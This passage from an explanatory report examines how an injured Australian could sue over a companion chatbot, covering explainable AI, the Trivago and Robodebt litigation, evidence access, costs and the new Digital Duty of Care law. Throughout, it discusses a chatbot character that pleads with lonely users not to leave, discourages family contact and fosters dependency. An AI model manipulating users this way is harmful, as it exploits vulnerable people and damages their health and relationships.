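The risk-utility proposal is Nguyen's, not Fraser's. Fraser's main work on safety-defect claims, the 2022 paper with Simcock and Snoswell, is about how to prove them. He has also named consumer law as one of the existing laws to rely on until Australia has what he calls "meaningful regulation".

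### Matching the explanation to the claim

Opacity is the difficulty of finding out how or why an AI system produced an output. One cause is secrecy, and courts have long been able to make companies disclose confidential material. Another is technical complexity, which is harder to deal with because even the developers may be unable to explain the output.

Explainable AI offers some help. Snoswell and colleagues describe a well-known example of an AI system mistaking a husky for a wolf. The explanation method covered different parts of the picture and recorded how the system's answer changed, which showed that the system had relied on snow in the background. The method's inventors had deliberately trained the system on pictures in which the wolves stood in snow. In a lawsuit, an explanation like this could direct attention from an unexplained error to a person's choice of training data.

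The 2022 paper's main recommendation is to fit the explanation to the facts the claimant must prove. Its options combine expert evidence, legal argument, court procedure and explainable AI, as Dela Cruz reported. The table applies the recommendation to the companion app, with examples that are not from the paper.

| Claim | What the claimant must show about the system | Evidence that could help |
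|---|---|---|
| Misleading conduct | The app did not behave as advertised | Replies from a large set of test conversations |
| Negligence | The company could have found the risk, and a precaution would have prevented the harm | Internal test results; replies with the pleading switched on and off |
| Safety defect | The app was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and this caused the injury | Rates of harmful replies to vulnerable users; the man's own chat logs |

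None of these claims requires a full account of the model's inner workings, though one could strengthen all of them. Explainable AI may show which words in the man's message led to a reply, but it cannot show whether he would have stayed well if he had received a different reply, which the court must also decide.

Snoswell and colleagues also warn that the usefulness of explainable AI in a lawsuit depends on the technology, the type of harm and, above all, how much access the injured person gets to the system. Lawyers and technical experts must work together closely, which takes deep expertise and is likely to be expensive. Lizzie O'Shea, a public interest solicitor whom Fraser and Stardust interviewed, also expected lawyers to need an expert to analyse code in such cases, but thought that "none of this is particularly difficult".

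### *ACCC v Trivago*

The 2022 paper starts from the case that the consumer regulator, the ACCC, brought against the hotel-booking company Trivago. Trivago had advertised heavily on television that its website would help people find the "best price" for a room. An algorithm chose which offer to display most prominently for each hotel. Booking sites paid Trivago a fee when someone clicked on their offers, and the ACCC alleged that the size of the fee often influenced the algorithm's choice.

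SCL's *The Deceptive Algorithm in Court* (2020), by the technology lawyer Peter Leonard, reports that the experts on both sides agreed that Trivago's algorithm had put a more expensive offer ahead of a cheaper one in 66.8% of the listings they examined. They disagreed about how much the fees mattered, but even Trivago's expert ranked them second among all the factors and put their share of the influence at 33.8% to 44.8%. Trivago also left out offers whose fee fell below a minimum, so the cheapest room sometimes did not appear.

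The Federal Court protected Trivago's intellectual property by setting rules for disclosing evidence. Accounts differ on how much the experts could see. Snoswell and colleagues write that the ACCC's expert produced compelling evidence "without full access" to the system, while Leonard reports that the experts had confidential access to the algorithm and could see inside the "black box". Leonard says the judge relied mainly on the results of test queries rather than on taking the algorithm apart. The ACCC also called a behavioural economist to explain how the order of offers might affect people's choices.

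The court ruled against Trivago in January 2020 and imposed the A$44.7 million penalty in April 2022. Snoswell and colleagues call the case encouraging because it shows that lawyers and experts can overcome opacity together. The case supports that conclusion when a court has to compare a public promise with many outputs.

### From the regulator's case to an injured person's

An injured person could use the ACCC's method to prove a defect. An expert could create test users who appear lonely or depressed, run many conversations with each test user, and count how often the chatbot discourages them from seeing their families. As in *Trivago*, the expert would not need to explain why the model wrote what it did.

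The evidence about a chatbot would be less clear, however. A hotel search is short and easy to repeat, whereas a chatbot's replies vary and may depend on months of earlier conversation. The company may also have replaced the model since the injury. SCL reported that even in *Trivago*, the two data science experts produced four different versions of the relevant answers after hundreds of pages of analysis.

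The ACCC also did not have to prove that the algorithm had injured anyone. It had to show that Trivago's claims were misleading, and a pattern across many searches was good evidence of that. If tests showed that the chatbot gave harmful advice in a third of conversations with depressed users, they might establish a safety defect, but the man in Sydney would still need his own chat logs and medical evidence to prove that the defect made him ill.

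A private claimant also lacks the ACCC's power to compel a company to hand over documents before suing it, and must ask a court instead. In 2022 Parliament made clear that the ACCC can send some of these demands overseas. A successful ACCC case can help a customer who later sues the same company for damages, because the facts the court found can generally serve as initial evidence. The ACCC can also bring a safety-defect claim on behalf of injured people who consent, but it has to choose which cases to pursue.

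### A proposed test for access to AI systems

A person who has to justify a request for evidence may need that evidence to do so. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, found this "Catch-22" repeatedly in mainly North American cases. Companies argued that claimants had not shown why they needed access, and that trade secrecy or users' privacy protected the material anyway.

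Cen and colleagues' clearest evidence comes from criminal cases in the United States involving TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA samples. Courts declined to order disclosure of its source code in 21 of the 24 proceedings they examined. One of these courts, in California, thought that published descriptions of the method were sufficient. A New Jersey court disagreed in *State v Pickett* (2021), partly because an audit of a similar program had found an undocumented design choice that could make a suspect look more likely to be guilty. Defence lawyers knew about that choice only because another court had ordered the release of the similar program's code.

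Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for judges deciding such disputes before trial. It draws on relevance, necessity and proportionality, and uses the legal claim as the baseline for how much access a party should get. This is close to the 2022 paper's idea of matching explanations to causes of action, but Cen and colleagues focus on what a company must hand over.

They also argue that one kind of access can often replace another. A company that refuses to disclose its model might let the claimant's expert send the model many test messages and study the user logs. For the man in Sydney, a preserved copy of the version he used, with its system prompt and his conversation history, could be more useful than the source code. But the expert would need enough computing power to run the tests, and Cen and colleagues count computing power among the resources that AI companies have and claimants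 usually lack.

Australian judges do not have to adopt the test, and Australian procedure already eases the Catch-22 somewhat. The Federal Court's rules on preliminary discovery allow someone who reasonably believes he may have a claim to seek documents that would help him decide whether to sue. He must first make reasonable inquiries and explain why the company probably has such documents. The man's chat logs might be enough to justify the request.

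## Remaining obstacles for injured people and the reforms Fraser weighs

Even if a court orders the app company to hand over its records, the man in Sydney has to pay lawyers and experts to make sense of them. If he loses, he will probably also have to pay much of the company's legal bill. Fraser and Stardust studied how people in Australia manage to bring public interest litigation over automated decision-making, and what would make it easier. Public interest litigation is court action meant to clarify or change law or practice beyond the claimant's own case. Automated decision-making includes simple government calculations as well as AI.

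### Twenty interviews

Fraser and Stardust found their first interviewees through their professional networks and the rest through those people's recommendations. The twenty interviewees included barristers, solicitors, policy advisers, academics and consumer advocates. The hour-long interviews were semi-structured, so the researchers had prepared topics but could follow up on answers. Interviewees could edit their transcripts. Fraser and Stardust then sorted the material by theme, looking for challenges, opportunities, barriers and enablers.

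A sample like this can reveal things that never appear in published judgments, such as why a lawyer turns a case down, but it can't show how common a problem is or how often a tactic works. People recruited through two researchers' contacts probably share some of the researchers' outlook, and the litigators in the group were the most positive about litigation. Fraser and Stardust also chose participants for their professional experience, so the evidence about the strain on claimants comes largely from lawyers and advocates.

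### Retrofitting old causes of action

Min Guo, a barrister who represented the claimants in the Robodebt class action, called this kind of work "retrofitting". A lawyer takes a cause of action that judges developed centuries ago, or a statute that Parliament wrote for another purpose, and adapts it to a new problem. One litigator did this when the government took phones away from people in immigration detention. He could find no human right to keep a phone, so he relied on the rule that the government needs a statutory basis to take someone's property.

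Retrofitting existing law can be slow. The barrister Michael Rivette spent 14 years, with others, extending the old action for breach of confidence to cover invasions of privacy. In *Giller v Procopets* (2008), Victoria's Court of Appeal allowed damages for breach of confidence for distress alone. A companion-app user whose intimate conversations leaked might therefore have a claim even without developing a psychiatric illness. Rivette also likes to add an untested claim to a conventional one, provided it does not hurt the client. If the court rejects both, the client may still win on appeal with the new argument.

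Fraser and Stardust drew three advantages of negligence from the interviews. Claimants can win money damages, judges have long adapted negligence to new technology, and claimants do not have to prove the defendant's state of mind. Damages matter because commercial funders and law firms will not take on the risk of a case without the prospect of being paid. Because state of mind is not at issue, the man in Sydney need not prove that anyone at the app company wanted users to become dependent, but he must still show that a reasonable company would have known of the risk. None of these advantages helps him prove causation, which is the weakest part of his claim.

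The interviewees were much more pessimistic about discrimination law, even though biased software looks like an obvious target for it. Awards are small, which puts off litigation funders. Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor at the University of New South Wales, said that the law assumes "bigoted humans". Australian courts do not strictly require a hostile motive, but a claimant alleging direct discrimination must link the treatment to a protected attribute such as race or sex. Software may instead rely on many innocent-looking details that correlate with such attributes.

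Indirect discrimination, where an unreasonable rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage, seems to fit better. But a specialist in the field told Fraser and Stardust that judges avoid deciding what is reasonable. A litigator who had worked with Indigenous communities found it easier to prove that a hospital was negligent than that it was racist, "even if the negligence was based on prejudice". A patient who sues for negligence may get damages, but the court never has to rule on the prejudice.

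### Costs, strain and settlements

Australian courts usually order the loser to pay a large part of the winner's legal costs. Many of the litigators thought these adverse costs orders deter people from suing. Class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of many, worsen the problem in one respect, because the whole group shares any compensation but only the lead claimant is liable for adverse costs.

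Some claimants can get protection against having to pay the other side's legal costs if they lose. A litigation funder may agree to cover these adverse costs, though interviewees said arranging this can be slow and difficult. In Victoria, the Supreme Court can let a law firm take a percentage of the proceeds of a class action, and the firm must then cover any adverse costs. In 2024 Parliament changed the rules for federal discrimination claims so that claimants who lose generally do not pay the other side's costs. Negligence claimants have no similar general protection.

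Commercial funding is expensive for the people it helps. In a franchisees' class action in which the Federal Court approved a A$12 million commission for the funder, deductions left group members with about 44% of the payout, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court approves $12m funder commission in franchisee settlement* (2026). One of Fraser and Stardust's interviewees, a former litigator, nevertheless warned against strictly capping what funders and lawyers can take, because they would then stop backing risky cases. Without that backing, many group members might receive nothing.

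Litigation is a personal burden as well as a financial one. The solicitor Lizzie O'Shea said that it "takes over your life". Guo mentioned the airing of "dirty laundry", which would be a particular problem for the man in Sydney because his best evidence is months of intimate conversation with a chatbot. The company's lawyers would want to read all of it, along with his medical records.

A claimant under that kind of pressure has good reasons to settle. Settling brings compensation and ends the case, but it leaves other injured people without a ruling they can rely on. Terry Carney, a professor who sat for many years on the tribunal that reviewed government decisions, told Fraser and Stardust that powerful defendants exploit this by settling cases one at a time, which hides the wider problem. He thought this tactic was one reason effective litigation over Robodebt took so long.

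### Robodebt

Robodebt was a federal government system for finding and recovering overpaid welfare benefits. It spread a person's annual income evenly over the year's fortnights, so someone who had worked for six months and then claimed benefits for six could appear to have earned money while on benefits. Between 2015 and 2019 the government wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing it money. Fraser and Stardust think the threat of legal liability stopped the scheme, which had continued despite tribunal decisions, news reports, an Ombudsman's report and a Senate committee.

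The first court cases went much as Carney described. Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, and the government wiped her debt before a judge could rule. Later that year the government conceded that Deanna Amato's debt was unlawful, and the court made its orders by consent.

A class action followed, based on negligence and unjust enrichment (keeping money one has no right to). It settled in 2020, and the Federal Court approved the settlement in 2021. Fraser and Stardust describe the settlement as an agreement to repay more than A$751 million and withdraw more than A$1 billion in debts. But the government had already announced most of the refunds in May 2020, during the case, and the settlement itself added A$112 million.

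A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, later uncovered information that the court did not have in 2021, and the claimants' lawyers appealed. On 23 June 2026 Justice Jonathan Beach approved a further A$548.5 million, as reported in SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Of this, A$475 million is compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. The people who represented the group received between A$20,000 and A$25,000 each for years of inconvenience. Omni Bridgeway, which funded the case, has appealed against a decision that halved its A$71 million commission, according to Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026).

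Lawsuits got money for Robodebt's victims when other kinds of oversight had failed. But the larger of the two settlements came only after a royal commission had collected the evidence, and few injured people can count on such an inquiry. Because the class action settled both times, no court decided whether the government had been negligent.

Robodebt was also unusually easy to bring as a group case, because the government used the same unlawful method on everyone and much of the loss was financial. Users of a companion chatbot would have had different conversations and different illnesses. A court could decide for all of them whether the company should have stopped its character from pleading with people who tried to leave, but each user would still have to prove that the pleading had made them ill.

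Some harm would not support a claim. Fraser and Stardust write that Australian law deals far better with concrete injuries to individuals than with harm to dignity, discrimination built into algorithms, or the spread of surveillance. If an app makes a million people slightly lonelier, probably none of them can sue. No one knows how many people chatbots have seriously harmed, but Fraser told the ABC that he suspected the known cases were "just the tip of the iceberg", as reported in the ADM+S Centre's *AI companions raise questions of connection, safety and responsibility* (2025).

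### Interviewees who doubt litigation

David Lindsay, a law professor at the University of Technology Sydney, objected that lawsuits come after the harm, when the aim should be to prevent it. He expected lawsuits to bring only incremental change. Kate Bower, then at the consumer group CHOICE, called litigation "the last stop" when other advocacy has failed. The legal scholar Vicki Sentas, who still takes part in public interest cases, warned that they can entrench an injustice.

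O'Shea thought that even losing a case could be useful. A Melbourne abortion clinic sued the city council for failing to stop people harassing its patients, and lost. After the ruling, politicians could no longer tell campaigners that the council was responsible. Victoria then created safe access zones around such clinics. That is encouraging for campaigners, but may be less so for an injured person who loses and has to pay the other side's legal costs.

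Lawsuits can also prevent some harm if companies change their products to avoid being sued. Rivette said companies learn from judgments where the "risk area" begins. This works only if companies expect that someone can afford to sue them and enough cases reach judgment.

### Reforms to help people sue

In 2022 Snoswell and colleagues suggested that regulators require AI companies to document their systems adequately. An expert could then start from the company's records instead of reconstructing how the system worked, which should make cases cheaper. But a claimant might still need a court order to see the documents, and records about a system can't prove what made one user ill. Snoswell and colleagues also wanted injured people to be able to sue even if a regulator could impose penalties.

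Fraser and Stardust want transparency at every stage, from the first suspicion that something is wrong to the trial. People need to know when an automated system has made a decision about them. Someone needs to collect complaints and look for patterns, because each complaint may seem trivial by itself. Journalists, researchers and regulators need enough access to investigate, and lawyers then need evidence they can use in court. The man in Sydney already knows he was talking to software, so he would benefit more from a complaints body that could tell him whether other users had also fallen ill.

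People who can't afford a lawyer can make little use of that information. Interviewees suggested a specialist digital legal centre, better referral networks and "hackathons" at which lawyers and technical experts prepare legal arguments before a suitable client appears. Guo went furthest, proposing a universal public legal service modelled on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

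The former Human Rights Commissioner Ed Santow pointed to Britain's protective costs orders, which limit in advance what a public interest claimant may have to pay in legal costs. Australia's Federal Court can also cap costs. Fraser and Stardust go further and want people to be able to bring public interest cases against companies and governments without any risk of having to pay the other side's costs. How much this would help the man in Sydney depends on how a public interest case is defined. English courts developed protective costs orders mainly for challenges to public bodies by people with little to gain personally, whereas he wants damages for his own illness.

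### Guardrails, humane design and an "off switch"

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, such as testing, documentation and human oversight. The following month, after news of the Character.AI lawsuit, Fraser argued that the guardrails should cover companion chatbots and the general-purpose models on which companies build them. The EU's AI Act does not class companion chatbots as high-risk, and essentially requires only that users know they are talking to a machine. Fraser thought this inadequate, because people attribute human traits to chatbots even when they know the chatbots are machines.

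If the guardrails covered general-purpose models, they would apply to the model developer. The man in Sydney has a weaker claim against the developer than against the app company. A developer that had to test for emotional dependency could hardly argue later that it was unforeseeable. The guardrails would not by themselves entitle anyone to damages, but the legal scholar Kimberlee Weatherall, whom Fraser and Stardust cite, expects this kind of regulation to create a "paper trail" that people can use to enforce other laws.

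Fraser also wanted the guardrails to require "thoughtful, humane design" of the way AI systems interact with people. This proposal addresses the problem that a company could test its software diligently and still sell a jealous character to lonely users. It would be hard to enforce without more specific rules, such as one against characters that plead with users to stay. Fraser's article did not propose a test for what counts as humane.

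His last proposal in 2024 was an "off switch", a power for regulators to take an AI system off the market if it causes harm or poses unacceptable risks. This would cover systems that had seemed low-risk at first and so were not subject to the guardrails. Ministers can already ban or recall unsafe consumer goods under the ACL, but a chatbot that runs on a company's servers may not count as goods. Withdrawing a product to protect future users would not help people it had already injured, and might also distress people who had come to depend on the product.

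The 2022 article, Fraser's 2024 and 2025 articles on chatbots and existing law, and Fraser and Stardust all take no position on strict liability (liability without fault) or on reversing the burden of proof. Fraser's preference for a standard of reasonableness in the EU's AI Act concerned what companies must do before selling a system, not who should pay after an injury, so it does not settle his view on either reform. Under strict liability, the man in Sydney would still have to prove causation. A reversed burden would help him more if it required the company to show that its app had not made him ill.

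### From new regulation to existing law

In October 2024 Fraser expected the guardrails perhaps within a year, but by mid-2025 was writing that momentum had stalled. Ed Husic, the minister who had promoted them, had lost his post, and the Trump administration was pressing American allies to go easier on US technology companies. Fraser urged lawyers and citizens to make better use of existing law "until we have meaningful regulation".

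This was mainly a change of emphasis. He had worked on claims under existing law since at least 2022, and he and Stardust had done their interviews before the government published the guardrails proposal. In 2025 they still called for the guardrails "as a matter of urgency", and they also wanted legislation to ban some uses of automated decision-making, such as social scoring.

The government's National AI Plan relies on existing law, and there is a good case for that. Technology-neutral rules do not go out of date with each new product, and Treasury's review found consumer law generally well adapted to AI. Fraser and Stardust agree that existing law applies, but they are less confident that injured people can enforce it. Robodebt supports their doubt, because the scheme ran for about four years even though the debts were already unlawful under ordinary law.

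The guardrails never reached Parliament as a bill, and the National AI Plan left them out. A later joint statement by ministers, the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, also omits them. It lists a digital duty of care, privacy reform, workplace safety, options in consumer law, and a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies. The Robodebt royal commission had recommended legislation on automated decisions in 2023. In *Chaney dubious about devil in the AI detail* (2026), Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, complained that three years had passed since then. The "mandatory" safeguards that Prime Minister Albanese announced in November 2026 may bring back some of what the guardrails would have required.

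### The Digital Duty of Care

The duty of care got much further, and Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care bill on 25 November. By September 2026 the government had accepted a review's finding that its online safety law had "not kept pace" with change, and it repeated the finding in the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026). The original plan relied on the eSafety Commissioner to enforce the duty and gave injured people no dedicated right to seek compensation, as the RMIT law lecturer Tina Popa pointed out in a university media release quoted in So's *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (2026). The governing Labor Party added a right to sue in a deal with the Greens to get the bill through the Senate, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026).

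Online services must take appropriate action to keep users safe, including from harm that their own features cause. The law covers chatbots, as Fraser wanted the guardrails to do. The government also intended it to apply to companies further up the supply chain, such as hosting services, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026). Chaney's lower-house amendment, reported in Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*, requires services to protect children, but not adults, from chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships.

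Called It, citing another news site's reading of the bill, reports that a claimant must show that the provider breached its duty and that the breach substantially contributed to the harm. This may be easier to prove than negligence, which requires showing that the harm would not have happened without the carelessness. One harmful conversation does not by itself establish a breach, so a complaint about a feature that operated for months would be stronger.

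According to *Called It*, courts will be able to award damages for emotional distress, which would go well beyond what negligence law allows. Taylor (2026), in *Digital duty of care laws*, mentions only a clearer route for "recognised psychological harm". If *Called It* is right, a user who became distressed but not ill could sue.

The duty and the right to sue start 12 months after Royal Assent, so the man in Sydney, who is already ill, will probably have to rely on the older law. Information Age says services must carry out annual risk assessments that cover addictive features. People harmed later may find evidence in those assessments, but they will still need money for lawyers and experts. Sarah Henderson, the opposition's communications spokesperson, criticised the law for its "undefined concepts of harm". Judges can define those concepts only if some early cases go to judgment instead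 of settling.
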